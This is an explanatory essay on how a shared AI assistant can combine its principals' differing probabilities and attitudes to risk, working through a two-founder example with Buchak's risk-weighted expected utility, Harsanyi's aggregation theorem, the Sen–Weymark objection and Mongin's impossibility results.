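# How an AI assistant should decide for principals who differ in beliefs and attitudes to risk

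## What does an assistant have to combine when its principals disagree?

An AI assistant that acts for several people or bodies, called its principals, has to turn their separate judgements into one decision. Principals may want different things, and they may disagree about how likely an event is or how much risk to run for the chance of a better result. Since the 1950s, economists and philosophers have studied the general problem of how a group should rank its options when nobody knows for certain what each option will lead to and the members differ in what they believe and value. Classical welfare economics, the study of how to judge whether one social arrangement is better than another, had left uncertainty out. Mongin and Pivato, in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, trace its inclusion to two papers that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1953 and 1955.

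Several companies now offer assistants that people can share. Shane (2026), in *The new CC, an AI agent built for families*, announced that Google was extending its CC agent to groups, starting with households. Oberoi (2026), in *This Google AI experiment wants to become your family’s unpaid intern*, reported that up to six people can share information with it. For workplaces, SpaceXSI's *Team Bots* (2026) describes a bot that a whole team uses with the same files and tools, while each person's conversations with it stay private. A firm's customers can also be principals. Anthropic counts three kinds of principal for its Claude models: itself, the operators who build products on Claude, and the end users of those products.

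The underlying models are mostly trained to serve one user. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, point out that the usual training data have a single "user" role, and that training on human feedback typically reduces preferences to a single score. When they tested 26 models on tasks with several users, even leading models often failed to keep stable priorities once the users' aims conflicted.

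### The two-founder case

Ana and Ben founded a company and share an assistant, which has to decide how the company will spend its development budget. Ana's product line gains if the industry adopts a technical standard, E, and Ben's gains if it does not. Under "wait and commit", the company waits until the industry has decided, then spends the whole budget on the line that gains. That line's founder gets 10 units of well-being and the other gets 0. Under "split now", the company divides the budget between the two lines today, and each founder gets 6 whatever the industry does.

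| Option | Industry adopts E | Industry does not adopt E |
|---|---|---|
| Wait and commit | Ana 10, Ben 0 | Ana 0, Ben 10 |
| Split now | Ana 6, Ben 6 | Ana 6, Ben 6 |

Ana puts the probability of adoption at 0.8. Ben puts it at 0.2.

Each column of the table is a state of the world, which is one way things may turn out, described fully enough to determine the outcome of every option. Each row is an option, which assigns an outcome to every state. A principal's beliefs are their subjective probabilities for the states. Ana and Ben are like people betting on a horse race, who each bring their own probabilities, rather than roulette players, who can all work from the same ones.

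A utility is a number for how much a principal values an outcome. In the table, utilities measure well-being, and we assume that a unit means as much in Ana's life as in Ben's. Economists often use the word more narrowly, for a number that only represents a person's choices under risk. Expected utility is the average of an option's utilities, weighted by their probabilities. For Ana, waiting has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. Ben's calculation is the same with the states reversed, so he also gets 8. Splitting has an expected utility of 6 for each of them, so both founders would rather wait.

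Yet in either state waiting produces 10 units in total, all of them for one founder, while splitting produces 12 and shares them equally.

### Why beliefs and values do not fix a choice

Expected utility gave a definite answer for Ana, but only because it has an attitude to risk built in. A person's attitude to risk is how they trade a sure result against a gamble, given their beliefs and the value they place on the outcomes. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) gives the example of two diners, Nate and Kate, who differ only in this attitude. They are choosing between restaurant A, which is new and popular but takes no reservations, and restaurant B, which is mediocre but takes them. Both value a dinner at A more than twice as much as one at B, and both think they have about an even chance of a table at A and are sure of one at B. Nate tries A,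 while Kate books B because she is less willing to gamble. If A is worth 10 to each of them, B 4 and a missed dinner 0, then trying A has an expected utility of 5 for both, against 4 for booking B. An assistant that maximised expected utility from their beliefs and values alone would therefore send Kate to the wrong restaurant.

Clatterbuck and colleagues use a third diner, Tate, to answer the objection that Kate simply likes reliability, so that B is worth more to her than it is to Nate. Tate does not mind risk but dislikes the food at A. Tate and Kate therefore book B for different reasons. If A began to take reservations, Kate would want to go there and Tate still would not. An assistant that had recorded only "prefers B" for both would then choose wrongly for Kate.

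Decision theorists disagree about whether Kate's caution is rational. A long tradition holds that maximising expected utility is the only rational policy, either because it follows from plausible axioms about preference or because it gives the best results in the long run. In *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022), Johanna Thoma describes a growing number of theorists who accept a wider range of attitudes to risk. Her example is a patient who values every year of life equally and must choose between a treatment that is certain to shorten life by 2 years and one with a 10% chance of shortening it by 18. The second treatment loses slightly fewer years on average, 1.8, but refusing it still seems perfectly reasonable. For an assistant, how people actually choose may matter more than whether their choices are rational. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite evidence from surveys, laboratories and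 real markets that most people are at least somewhat averse to risk in most situations, so an assistant that ignores risk aversion will regularly choose what its principals would not.

### Two ways to model caution

The older way keeps the expected utility formula and changes the utilities. Suppose a founder's utility is the square root of well-being, so that each extra unit adds less than the one before. For Ana, waiting then scores 0.8 × √10, about 2.53, and splitting scores √6, about 2.45. She still prefers to wait, but by a smaller margin, because waiting is now as good as a certain 6.4 units, down from 8.

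The drawback of this method is that utility no longer measures well-being. Ana's tenth unit may do her just as much good as the first, and her utility function would still be a square root, because it is chosen to reproduce her cautious choices. Mongin and Pivato give the standard warning about reading too much into such numbers. If someone prefers a certain $500 to an even chance of $1,000 or nothing, their utility must rise more between $0 and $500 than between $500 and $1,000. This inequality only restates the choice, so it doesn't show that the first $500 would do the person more good than the second.

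The philosopher Lara Buchak prefers to leave utility as a measure of how much a person values an outcome, and to give caution a function of its own. Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, sets out the resulting rule, risk-weighted expected utility. Start from the worst outcome, which the person is sure to equal or beat. Then add each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. With two outcomes, where p is the probability of the better one, the rule is:

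REU = u(worse) + r(p) × (u(better) − u(worse))

The function r never decreases, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², uncertain improvements get less weight than their probability, so the person is cautious.

Buchak gives the example of a choice between a dull, stable job with utility 4 and a start-up that may fail (utility 1, probability 0.2), do moderately well (4, probability 0.5), do very well (6, probability 0.29) or succeed spectacularly (7, probability 0.01). Expected utility slightly favours the start-up, 4.01 to 4. With r(p) = p², the start-up is worth the assured 1 plus 0.8² × 3, 0.3² × 2 and 0.01² × 1, or about 3.10, so a cautious person takes the stable job. Someone drawn to risk, with r(p) = √p, values the start-up at 4.88. Likewise, in Kate's booking, an even chance of a dinner worth 10 is worth 0.5² × 10 = 2.5 to a diner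 with r(p) = p², less than the 4 on offer at B.

If both founders are cautious in this way, Ana values waiting at 0 + 0.8² × 10 = 6.4, and so does Ben, whose probability of winning is also 0.8. Both still prefer waiting to a certain 6. If they are considerably more cautious, with r(p) = p³, the value of waiting falls to 5.12 and both would split. In general, a founder with these beliefs waits as long as r(0.8) is above 0.6. If only one of them is cautious enough to split, they disagree, even though neither has changed any probabilities or judgements of value.

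The two models of caution both value waiting at 6.4 because the worst outcome happens to be 0. Suppose each founder also receives 10 units whatever happens, so that waiting now leads to 20 or 10. Waiting is then as good as a certain 17.7 for the founder with square-root utility, and as good as a certain 16.4 for the founder with r(p) = p². If both are offered a certain 17 instead, the risk-weighting founder takes it and the square-root founder waits. An assistant that had seen only the original decision could not have known which founder it was working for.

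Some patterns of choice fit only one of the models. In a puzzle that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953, which Clatterbuck and colleagues retell, people first choose between a certain $1 million and a gamble with a 0.89 chance of $1 million, a 0.10 chance of $5 million and a 0.01 chance of nothing. Most take the certain $1 million. They then choose between a 0.11 chance of $1 million and a 0.10 chance of $5 million, and most take the chance of $5 million. Expected utility can't produce both choices, whatever utilities people assign to money. If getting nothing has utility 0, the first choice requires 0.11 times the utility of $1 million to exceed 0.10 times the utility of $5 million, and the second requires the reverse. Under Buchak's rule with r(p) = p², both choices follow whenever $5 million has between 1.21 and 2.99 times the utility of $1 million.

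To get that extra reach, Buchak's rule gives up some of the axioms that support expected utility, and anyone who finds those axioms compelling will see this as a drawback. Thoma also describes a third group of theories, which attach utility to chances themselves or to the riskiness of an act. The most recent work on Buchak's version is Easwaran's *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* (2026).

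### Before and after the uncertainty resolves

Ana and Ben both prefer to wait, and a natural view is that an assistant has no business overruling two principals who agree. The ex ante Pareto principle generalizes this: if every principal prefers one uncertain option to another, given their own beliefs, then the group should prefer it too. ("Ex ante" means before the uncertainty resolves.) By this principle, the company should wait. Thoma argues that the principle is hard to avoid for anyone who thinks we should defer to a person's attitude to risk when choosing for them. Such deference is itself open to dispute, and Clatterbuck and colleagues contrast assistants that act as proxies, copying their user's attitude to risk, with off-the-shelf tools whose attitude is set or limited by developers.

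Under an ex post criterion, the assistant first judges how good each final outcome would be for the group as a whole, then applies a rule for uncertainty to those judgements. If the good of the group is total well-being, splitting gives 12 against 10 whether or not the industry adopts E. If equality matters too, splitting looks better still. The only rule for uncertainty the assistant needs here is statewise dominance, a very weak rule which says that an option is better if its outcome is better in every possible state. By that rule the company should split.

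The two answers contradict each other, and more information about the standard would not resolve the contradiction. Waiting yields a total of 10 in both states, so its expected total is 10 under any probability, including Ana's and Ben's. The founders agree to wait only because they use different probabilities. If both are risk-neutral, Ana prefers to wait only when the probability of adoption is above 0.6, and Ben only when it is below 0.4. Each expects 8 units from waiting, a combined 16, but the actual total will be only 10. Under Ana's probability, Ben can expect only 2.

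A defender of waiting could fairly object that the ex post verdict depends on a judgement neither founder made, about how to weigh one founder's gain against the other's loss. Once the industry has decided, Ana and Ben will not agree that splitting would have been better, because the winner will be glad they waited. Splitting scores higher in both states as long as Ana's share of the weight is between 0.4 and 0.6. At 0.7, waiting scores 7 if the industry adopts E and 3 if it does not, while splitting scores 6 either way. Neither option is then better in both states, so the assistant needs a group probability that the industry will adopt E after all, and should wait only if it is above 0.75. But two co-founders could hardly accept an assistant that counted one of them more than twice as much as the other, and with nearly equal weights the contradiction remains.

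Mongin and Pivato discuss a similar case. Two people each assign probability 0.6 to a different one of two states and 0.4 to the other. Each gains 20 if the state they think likelier occurs and loses 10 if it doesn't, so each expects 8 from the gamble and 0 from declining it. Their total is 10 in either state if they gamble and 0 if they decline. An assistant that added up well-being would therefore accept the gamble, and the only reason to decline is concern for whoever loses. Ana and Ben's case is worse, because waiting lowers their total well-being as well as making it unequal. More generally, Mongin proved in 1995 that the ex ante and ex post approaches are incompatible under quite general conditions when people differ in both beliefs and utilities.

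An assistant's designers can run into the conflict without noticing. Yang and colleagues define a multi-user assistant's task as maximising a weighted sum of the users' utilities, within limits set by each user's authority and access rights. They take the weights as given and leave the general problem of combining preferences to future work. Their formula has no separate terms for users' beliefs or attitudes to risk, so the designer has to decide what to enter as a "utility". With equal weights, waiting wins by 16 to 12 if the designer enters each founder's own expected utility, but splitting wins by 12 to 10, whichever way the industry goes, if the designer enters the well-being each founder would actually receive.

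## How do risk attitudes combine when the principals share beliefs?

The two ways of scoring the founders' options gave different results because Ana and Ben put different probabilities on the same event. Suppose instead that they agree on every probability and differ only in their attitudes to risk. Harsanyi (1955) proved in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* that if such a group meets a few conditions, all standard in economics, it must rank its options by a weighted sum of its members' utilities. The utilities in this theorem only represent choices under risk, and much of the later argument is about whether they also measure well-being.

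### Harsanyi's theorem

The theorem assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities and that both the individual members and the group maximise expected utility. Expected utility rests on axioms such as the four listed in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025). A person can compare any two options, and the comparisons never run in a circle. If one option is better than another, mixing the same chance of a third option into both does not change which is better. And no outcome is so good or so bad that even the smallest chance of it outweighs everything else.

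The remaining assumption is the ex ante Pareto principle, here in a slightly fuller form. If every member is indifferent between two options, so is the group. If at least one member prefers an option and nobody prefers the alternative, the group prefers it as well. For two founders the conclusion is then

W = a × U(Ana) + b × U(Ben)

where W is the group's utility and the weights a and b are positive.

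Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give a proof that needs almost no mathematics. Each founder's utility runs from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best. The outcome (a, b) gives Ana utility a and Ben utility b. The group's utility for that outcome is W(a, b), scaled so that W(0, 0) = 0 and W(1, 1) = 1.

Now compare two coin tosses. One leads to (a, b) on heads and (0, 0) on tails. The other leads to (a, 0) on heads and (0, b) on tails. Ana has an even chance of a or 0 in both, and Ben an even chance of b or 0, so neither of them cares which coin the group tosses. By the Pareto principle the group does not care either. Since it maximises expected utility,

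½W(a, b) + ½W(0, 0) = ½W(a, 0) + ½W(0, b)

and because W(0, 0) = 0, it follows that W(a, b) = W(a, 0) + W(0, b). The group's utility splits into a part for Ana and a part for Ben.

Ana's part must also be proportional to her utility. By the construction of her scale, she is indifferent between a sure utility of a and a lottery that gives her best outcome with probability a and her worst otherwise. If Ben gets 0 in either case, the group must be indifferent too, so W(a, 0) = a × W(1, 0). The same reasoning for Ben gives W(0, b) = b × W(0, 1), and therefore

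W(a, b) = a × W(1, 0) + b × W(0, 1).

The two weights are W(1, 0) and W(0, 1).

This proof assumes that any outcome for Ana can occur alongside any outcome for Ben. Harsanyi's proof did too, though he made the assumption explicit only in 1992. Later proofs don't need it, but they use harder mathematics, and without the assumption the weights may not be unique.

A critic might object that a group that dislikes inequality could care which coin toss it faces. Under one, the founders do well or badly together, and under the other, one founder gains while the other gets nothing. The Pareto principle doesn't let the group care about this difference, because neither founder does. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that expected utility for the group leaves no room for giving people a fair chance. Zuber (2015) found that in a wide class of models of choice, the aggregation fails unless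 everyone maximises expected utility with the same beliefs.

### Why ex ante and ex post judgements coincide

Let p be the probability of one state and 1 − p that of the other. An ex ante calculation finds each founder's expected utility and then adds the two. An ex post calculation adds the founders' utilities within each state and then averages these sums over the states, weighted by their probabilities. Because Ana and Ben share the same p, both calculations add the same four terms and give the same result.

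In the two-founder case, suppose again that utility measures well-being, and that both founders are risk-neutral. If they share a probability of adoption, the troublesome agreement to wait cannot arise, because Ana wants to wait only when that probability is above 0.6 and Ben only when it is below 0.4. At 0.5, each expects 5 units from waiting and 6 from splitting, so both would split. At 0.8, Ana still wants to wait and Ben does not, but splitting has the higher total both ex ante and ex post, by 12 to 10.

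The philosopher Cibinel describes a version of the result that relies on ex ante Pareto, statewise dominance and some other weak assumptions. The first two conflicted when the founders' probabilities differed, but with shared probabilities they jointly lead to the sum.

### How the weights make a group bold or cautious

Suppose the company will pay each founder the same bonus of x dollars. For choices under risk, Ana's utility is x/100, so she is risk-neutral, and Ben's is √x/10, so he is cautious. The assistant can accept a fixed bonus or an even chance of $0 or $100. The gamble has an expected utility of 0.5 for each founder. Ana would therefore exchange it for $50, and Ben for only $25, because √25/10 is also 0.5.

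With equal weights, the group's utility for a fixed bonus of x dollars is half of x/100 plus half of √x/10. This reaches 0.5 at about $38.20, so the group values the gamble the same as a sure $38.20. With a weight of two-thirds on Ben, the figure drops to about $33.80. If the company offers a fixed $36, an assistant with equal weights gambles, while one that gives Ben two-thirds of the weight takes the money. The choice of weights therefore partly determines how cautious the assistant is. Positive weights always keep the figure between $25 and $50, so the assistant never overrules the founders when they agree. For offers within that range, its choice depends on the weights.

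Fixed weights also don't produce a fixed degree of caution. With equal weights, the group would exchange an even chance of $0 or $1 for about 27 cents, close to Ben's 25 cents. It would exchange an even chance of $0 or $10,000 for about $4,807, close to Ana's $5,000. Ben's utility rises steeply at first and then flattens, so it dominates the sum when the stakes are small and hardly matters when they are large. If a designer tuned the weights on small everyday decisions, the assistant would be nearly as willing as Ana to take risks on large ones, which may be the opposite of what the founders want.

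### The Sen–Weymark objection

If the assistant maximizes a weighted sum of the founders' utilities, their attitudes to risk can affect how it divides money between them even when nothing is uncertain. Suppose it has $100 to divide, and every dollar does Ana and Ben the same amount of good, but Ben is more careful with gambles. Total well-being is then the same however the assistant divides the money. Yet the equally weighted sum of their utilities is highest when Ana gets $75 and Ben gets $25 (1.25, against about 1.21 for equal shares). With two-thirds of the weight on Ben, the sum is highest when he gets the whole $100.

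This is the practical side of an objection that the economist Amartya Sen raised against Harsanyi, who had presented the theorem as a new foundation for utilitarianism. Utilitarians want to maximise total well-being, but Harsanyi's formula adds up numbers constructed only to reproduce people's choices between lotteries. Sen wrote in 1977 that the theorem "does not yield utilitarianism as such – only linearity"; *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* (Fleurbaey and Mongin, 2015) quotes the remark.

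John Weymark made a related point in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism* (1991). We could cube Ben's expected utility for every option, and the new numbers would rank his options as before. But they would no longer be expected utilities, and the group's formula would no longer be a plain sum. The additive form therefore cannot show that well-being adds up, because it depends on a convention about how to write down people's preferences.

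In a 1977 rejoinder, reproduced in Greaves's *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Harsanyi dismissed using these utilities to represent people's interests while refusing to call them welfare as a "camouflage operation". He also argued that they record more than gambling habits. If Ben is indifferent between a sure $25 and an even chance of $0 or $100, the step from $0 to $25 is as large on his utility scale as the step from $25 to $100. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, holds that such comparisons have a direct meaning in behaviour. Harsanyi (1987), in *Von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities, Risk Taking, and Welfare*, stresses that the underlying theory disregards any pleasure or displeasure in gambling itself.

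That answer covers a Ben who hates casinos, but not one who has no feelings about gambling, benefits equally from every dollar, and still would not stake a sure $30 on a coin toss.

Greaves gives Harsanyi a better defence by doubting that this second Ben is well defined. If one box is "twice the size" of another, the phrase could refer to its height, its volume or the area of a face. Greaves argues that "well-being", as utilitarians used the word before modern decision theory, was similarly unclear about how to measure differences. Harsanyi chose one way to make it precise, and there was no established quantity that he could have confused with his own. Health economists, for instance, use a different way. They ask how many years in one state are worth one year in a better state, which assumes that a person's good adds up over the years. If Greaves is right, the dispute is largely about the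 meaning of a word, but an assistant's designer would still have to decide whether Ben should get $25 or $50.

Fleurbaey and Mongin try to prove a link between well-being and utility for choices under risk. They start from a utilitarian who ranks sure outcomes by total well-being, and assume that this ranking can be extended to lotteries in a way that meets Harsanyi's conditions. It follows that each person's well-being and utility must be the same quantity, apart from the choice of zero and unit. Anyone else who accepts the conditions must then maximise a weighted sum of well-being.

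But the assumption excludes the case that worried Sen. Our utilitarian is indifferent between all divisions of the $100, whereas every positively weighted sum of Ana's and Ben's utilities favours some divisions over others, so the required extension does not exist. In *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories*, Hosoya (2023) reached a similar result but drew the opposite conclusion. He combined Harsanyi's theorem with a parallel one about utilities that measure how strongly a person prefers one thing to another. If both theorems hold, the two kinds of utility coincide for everyone. Hosoya found this so paradoxical that he concluded one of Harsanyi's axioms must be much stronger than it looks.

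### Treating people differently because of their attitude to risk

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add a principle of impartiality, by which swapping two people's levels of well-being makes an outcome neither better nor worse. Ana at level w and Ben at level v must then be as good as Ana at v and Ben at w. The sum can satisfy this for all levels only if Ana and Ben have the same utility function, apart from a constant. Everyone would therefore need the same attitude to risk, which Gustafsson and Kowalczyk find incredible. In the division of the $100, Ana and Ben have different attitudes, and the sum falls from 1.25 to about 1.12 when Ana at 75 and Ben at 25 swap levels. An assistant whose principals differ in their attitudes to risk has to give up impartiality, the Pareto principle or expected utility for the group.

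A recent reading of the theorem, risk-prioritarianism, gives up this form of impartiality. Risk-prioritarians accept Sen and Weymark's point that well-being has its own measure, and they keep Harsanyi's sum. The name comes from prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Prioritarians apply one scale of priority to everybody, whereas risk-prioritarians base each person's scale on their attitude to risk. With equal weights, an extra dollar counts for more if it goes to Ben than to Ana until Ben has $25, and for less after that, which is why the assistant stopped giving him money at $25. Doubling Ben's weight relative to Ana's moves the turning point to $100.

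An obvious objection is that this treats Ana and Ben differently for no good reason, since neither has gambled and a dollar does them equal good. Risk-prioritarians can reply that nobody is favoured for who they are, since Ana and Ben would swap treatment if they swapped attitudes. They also argue that both would accept the policy in advance. Suppose good and bad years are equally likely, a bad year would leave each founder with $0 and a good year with $80, and the assistant will have $20 to give to one of them. If it tosses a coin to choose, each founder has equal chances of ending with $0, $20, $80 or $100. If it promises the $20 to Ben in a bad year and to Ana in a good one, Ben ends with $20 or $80 and Ana with $0 or $100. Each still expects $50 on average. Ana is indifferent between the two policies, and Ben prefers the promise because it raises his expected utility from about 0.59 to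 0.67.

The argument works best for principals who share an assistant for years and can settle the policy beforehand. It is much weaker for a single division of money. If the bad year has already come and there was never a chance of a good one, Ana can fairly complain that she got nothing in return for taking less.

### Who sets the weights

Harsanyi proved that the weights exist, but his theorem leaves their values open. In the proof, Ana's weight was W(1, 0), the group's utility for the outcome that is best for her and worst for Ben. This equals the probability p at which the group would be indifferent between that outcome and a gamble that gives both people their best outcome with probability p and their worst otherwise. If p is one half, the weights are equal. The weights therefore summarise preferences that the group already has. A shared assistant usually has no such group preferences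 to consult, so its principals or its designer must supply the weights.

The instruction to count everyone equally is incomplete, because the unit of each person's utility is arbitrary. If we write Ben's utility as √x/5, it represents the same choices, but equal weights now give the $33.8 that previously required two-thirds of the weight on Ben. One remedy is to make every scale run from 0 at the worst available outcome to 1 at the best, but the result then depends on which outcomes are available. If the largest possible bonus rises from $100 to $400 and we rescale both utilities, the group's price for the original gamble falls from $38.2 to $33.8, although nobody's attitude has changed.

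Mongin and Pivato say that Harsanyi saw the difficulty in 1955, when he accepted that each observer would have a personal set of weights. He later proposed choosing the utility scales so that the weights would be equal, but they object that none of the theorem's assumptions justifies this. Mongin (1994) recast the theorem in a richer framework, which can keep the weights the same when people's utilities change, and argued that this answers at least one of Sen's major objections. Treating people equally still requires a further principle and a common unit in which to apply it.

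Harsanyi held that this unit has to come from comparing how much different people gain. We try to do this when we give a spare concert ticket to the friend who would enjoy it most. He thought such comparisons were meaningful but expected significant errors, especially about people whose backgrounds differ greatly from ours. An assistant that estimated its principals' weights this way would make similar errors. If it gave Ben too much weight, his share would grow and the whole company would become more cautious.

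## Why does respect for unanimity break down when beliefs differ?

Harsanyi's formula works for principals who agree on every probability, but Ana and Ben do not. Suppose a designer wants the founders' assistant to maximise expected utility for the group and to follow the founders whenever they agree. When the founders differ in both beliefs and values, the assistant can generally do this only by adopting one founder's beliefs and values. Mongin proved the best-known version of this result in 1995, after others had found narrower ones.

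### Earlier results

Mongin and Pivato trace the problem to welfare economists, including Starr in 1973 and Hammond in 1981. Their arguments relied on three assumptions from the theory of markets that turned out to be unnecessary: outcomes are bundles of goods, people always want more of them, and utility functions are smooth.

Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs*, asked whether a group could decide as a rational individual does in the textbook account, by forming probabilities and utilities independently and then maximising expected utility. In their model, the group's probabilities depend only on its members' probabilities, and its utilities only on their utilities. If all the members hold the same belief, the group holds it too, and the group never picks an option when every member would prefer another.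 Hylland and Zeckhauser proved that the group's beliefs must then always be those of one particular member. A software designer might naturally separate beliefs from values in the same way, with one component to estimate what will happen and another to weigh the users' interests.

Their theorem is about procedures that must work for any combination of beliefs and values, so it leaves open whether a procedure could work for a particular pair such as Ana and Ben. In 1989, Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish largely ruled out that possibility with a result for two people whose preferences are fixed in advance.

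### Mongin's theorem

Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, extended the result to groups of any size. He used Leonard Savage's 1954 framework, which most economists treat as the standard account of choice under uncertainty. In this framework, people rank options and don't have to report probabilities. Savage proved that if a person's ranking satisfies seven axioms, the person chooses as if maximising expected utility. The ranking determines the person's probabilities uniquely, and it determines their utility function except for the choice of its zero and unit.

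Three of Savage's requirements matter here. Under the sure-thing principle, if two options have the same outcome in some state, that outcome does not affect which option is better. Under state independence, a person ranks outcomes the same way whichever state occurs. The third requirement lets us divide events into ever smaller ones.

Mongin's *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* gives the example of an insurer who consults a panel of experts about a new policy but doesn't know how to elicit their probabilities. The insurer can only ask them to rank possible versions of the policy and then combine the rankings. An assistant that learns from its principals' choices is in much the same position.

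Mongin assumes that every member's preferences and the group's ranking satisfy Savage's axioms. He then adds a weak or strong version of the ex ante Pareto principle. The weak version applies only when every member strictly prefers one option to another. The strong version, which Harsanyi used, covers more cases.

The members must also be sufficiently diverse. For two people, this means that their probabilities differ and neither person's utility function is a rescaled or reversed copy of the other's. Under the weak principle, the group must then adopt one person's probabilities and utilities. Under the strong principle, no group ranking meets the conditions, not even one that copies a single person's.

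### A proof for Ana and Ben

Suppose both founders are risk-neutral, so each one's utility equals the units of well-being they receive. Suppose also that if Ana gets a units and Ben gets b, the group's utility is the weighted average wa + (1 − w)b, where Ana's weight w is between 0 and 1. Harsanyi's theorem supports using a weighted average if the founders can also rank coin tosses and other lotteries with known odds, because they agree on the probabilities for those.

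Now suppose splitting gives each founder s units instead of 6. Both founders value waiting at 8, so they both prefer waiting to any split with s below 8. Under the weak Pareto principle, the group must prefer waiting too. Since the group's utility for s units each is s, it must value waiting at 8 or more. If it valued waiting at 7.5, it would choose a split of 7.8 each, even though both founders would prefer to wait.

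Let p be the group's probability that the industry will adopt the standard. Waiting gives Ana 10 units if it does and Ben 10 if it does not, so the group values waiting at

10[pw + (1 − p)(1 − w)].

The founders' shared preferences also limit p. A grant might pay each founder 10 units if the industry adopts E and nothing otherwise. Ana values the grant at 8 and Ben at 2. Both prefer the grant to any sure amount below 2 each, and any sure amount above 8 each to the grant. The group values the grant at 10p, so p must lie between 0.2 and 0.8.

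The table gives the group's value for waiting across this range.

| Ana's weight (w) | p = 0.2 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| 0.3 | 6.2 | 5 | 3.8 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.7 | 3.8 | 5 | 6.2 |
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 8 |

The value is linear in p when the weight w is fixed, and linear in w when p is fixed, so the highest values are at the corners of the table. Waiting reaches 8 only when w = 1 and p = 0.8, which are Ana's values and belief, or when w = 0 and p = 0.2, which are Ben's.

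The strong principle also rules out these corners. Suppose w = 1 and Ben gets one more unit while Ana's share stays the same. Ben prefers the change and Ana is indifferent, so the group should prefer it, but the group's utility is the same as before.

The original split of 6 units each does not prove all this by itself. An assistant with w = 0.7 and p = 0.8 values waiting at 6.2, so it would wait, as both founders want. It would overrule them only if the split gave them more, say 7 units each. The proof leads to dictatorship because it applies the Pareto principle to every option the founders could face. A designer who knows that only a few decisions will come up has more freedom than the theorem implies.

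### One probability for two bets

A second proof uses the strong principle's rule about indifference and makes the cause easier to see. Suppose that only Ana stands to gain, and she gets 10 units if the industry adopts E. She is indifferent between this bet and a sure 8 units, and Ben is indifferent because he gains nothing either way. The group must then be indifferent too, so 10pw = 8w, where p is the group's probability that the industry adopts E and w is Ana's weight. This means p must be 0.8 unless Ana's weight is 0. If instead only Ben stands to gain from the same bet, and he is indifferent between it and a sure 2 units, p must be 0.2 unless his weight is 0. To respect both founders, the assistant would have to use Ana's probability for her gains and Ben's for his, but it has only one probability for the event. Mongin's general proof uses the same algebra.

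Even a tiny difference in beliefs can break respect for unanimity. If Ana's probability were 0.51 and Ben's 0.49, each would value waiting at 5.1, and the group could match that value only by copying one of them. An assistant with equal weights would value waiting at 5, so it would overrule the founders only about splits that paid each of them between 5 and 5.1. The theorem applies to small and large disagreements alike, but the practical conflict is much smaller when the founders nearly agree and the stakes are modest.

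The founders' probabilities don't have to lie on opposite sides of one half either. Suppose Ana's probability of adoption is 0.8, Ben's is 0.7, and both trust a spinner to stop on red two times out of three. Ana's probability that the industry adopts E and the spinner stops on red is about 0.53, and Ben's is about 0.47, so they disagree about which way to bet. In Savage's framework, events can be divided finely enough that such a case can always be constructed. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, concludes that people with different probabilities and opposed tastes will agree for conflicting reasons in infinitely many cases, and he denies that such agreements should bind anyone.

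### Three or more principals

In larger groups, differences between members are not enough to make respect for unanimity break down. Mongin's condition on utilities is that each member has a preference between some two outcomes, possibly lotteries, that everyone else regards as equally good. His condition on probabilities is that no member's probabilities are a weighted combination of the others', which requires at least as many states as people. Under the weak Pareto principle, the group must adopt one member's probabilities if the condition on utilities holds, and one member's utilities if the condition on probabilities holds. If both conditions hold, the group must take its probabilities and utilities from the same member.

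When these conditions fail, a genuine compromise can exist. Suppose an investor, Cleo, joins Ana and Ben, who hold their original beliefs. Cleo gains a unit whenever Ana does, loses a unit whenever Ben gains one, and puts the probability of adoption at 0.1. One compromise adds the three expected utilities with weights of 1 for Ana, 1.4 for Ben and 1 for Cleo. This sum ranks every option exactly as a single expected-utility maximiser would if they put the probability of adoption at 0.45 and counted Ana's units five times as heavily as Ben's. The ranking satisfies even the strong Pareto principle and differs from each person's own ranking.

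The compromise is possible because Cleo disagrees with preferences the founders share. Her expected utility is −8 for waiting and 0 for splitting, so the three no longer agree to wait. But if Cleo also had an interest of her own that the founders didn't share, Mongin's condition on utilities would hold again and the compromise would no longer be possible.

### Values that depend on the state

State independence looks like the easiest of Savage's requirements to give up. Money may be worth less to someone who is about to die, for example, and people buy insurance partly because their needs change with events. Mongin examined in 1998 whether dropping this requirement would avoid the breakdown.

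The assistant can average the two founders' expected utilities, and it will then never go against a unanimous preference. If the industry adopts E, each unit of Ana's utility counts for 0.4 and each unit of Ben's for 0.1. If it does not, Ana's count for 0.1 and Ben's for 0.4. Waiting scores 8 and splitting scores 6.

But we can no longer tell what the assistant believes. The weights of 0.4 and 0.1 could come from multiplying a probability of 0.5 by weights of 0.8 and 0.2, or a probability of 0.2 by weights of 2 and 0.5. As Mongin puts it, "Bayesianism vanishes at the same time as the paradox," because an assistant without a definite probability isn't Bayesian in any useful sense.

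In 1983, the economists Karni, Schmeidler and Vind proposed a way to recover the missing probability. They use people's actual preferences together with the preferences people would have if the probabilities were some stated numbers. If we tell Ana and Ben to suppose that the probability of adoption is 0.5, both value waiting at 5 and would rather split. The assistant would still wait, because its adjusted weights give waiting 4 points and splitting 3 in either state, so changing the probability cannot change its choice. It would therefore overrule a preference that the founders share once they reason from the same belief.

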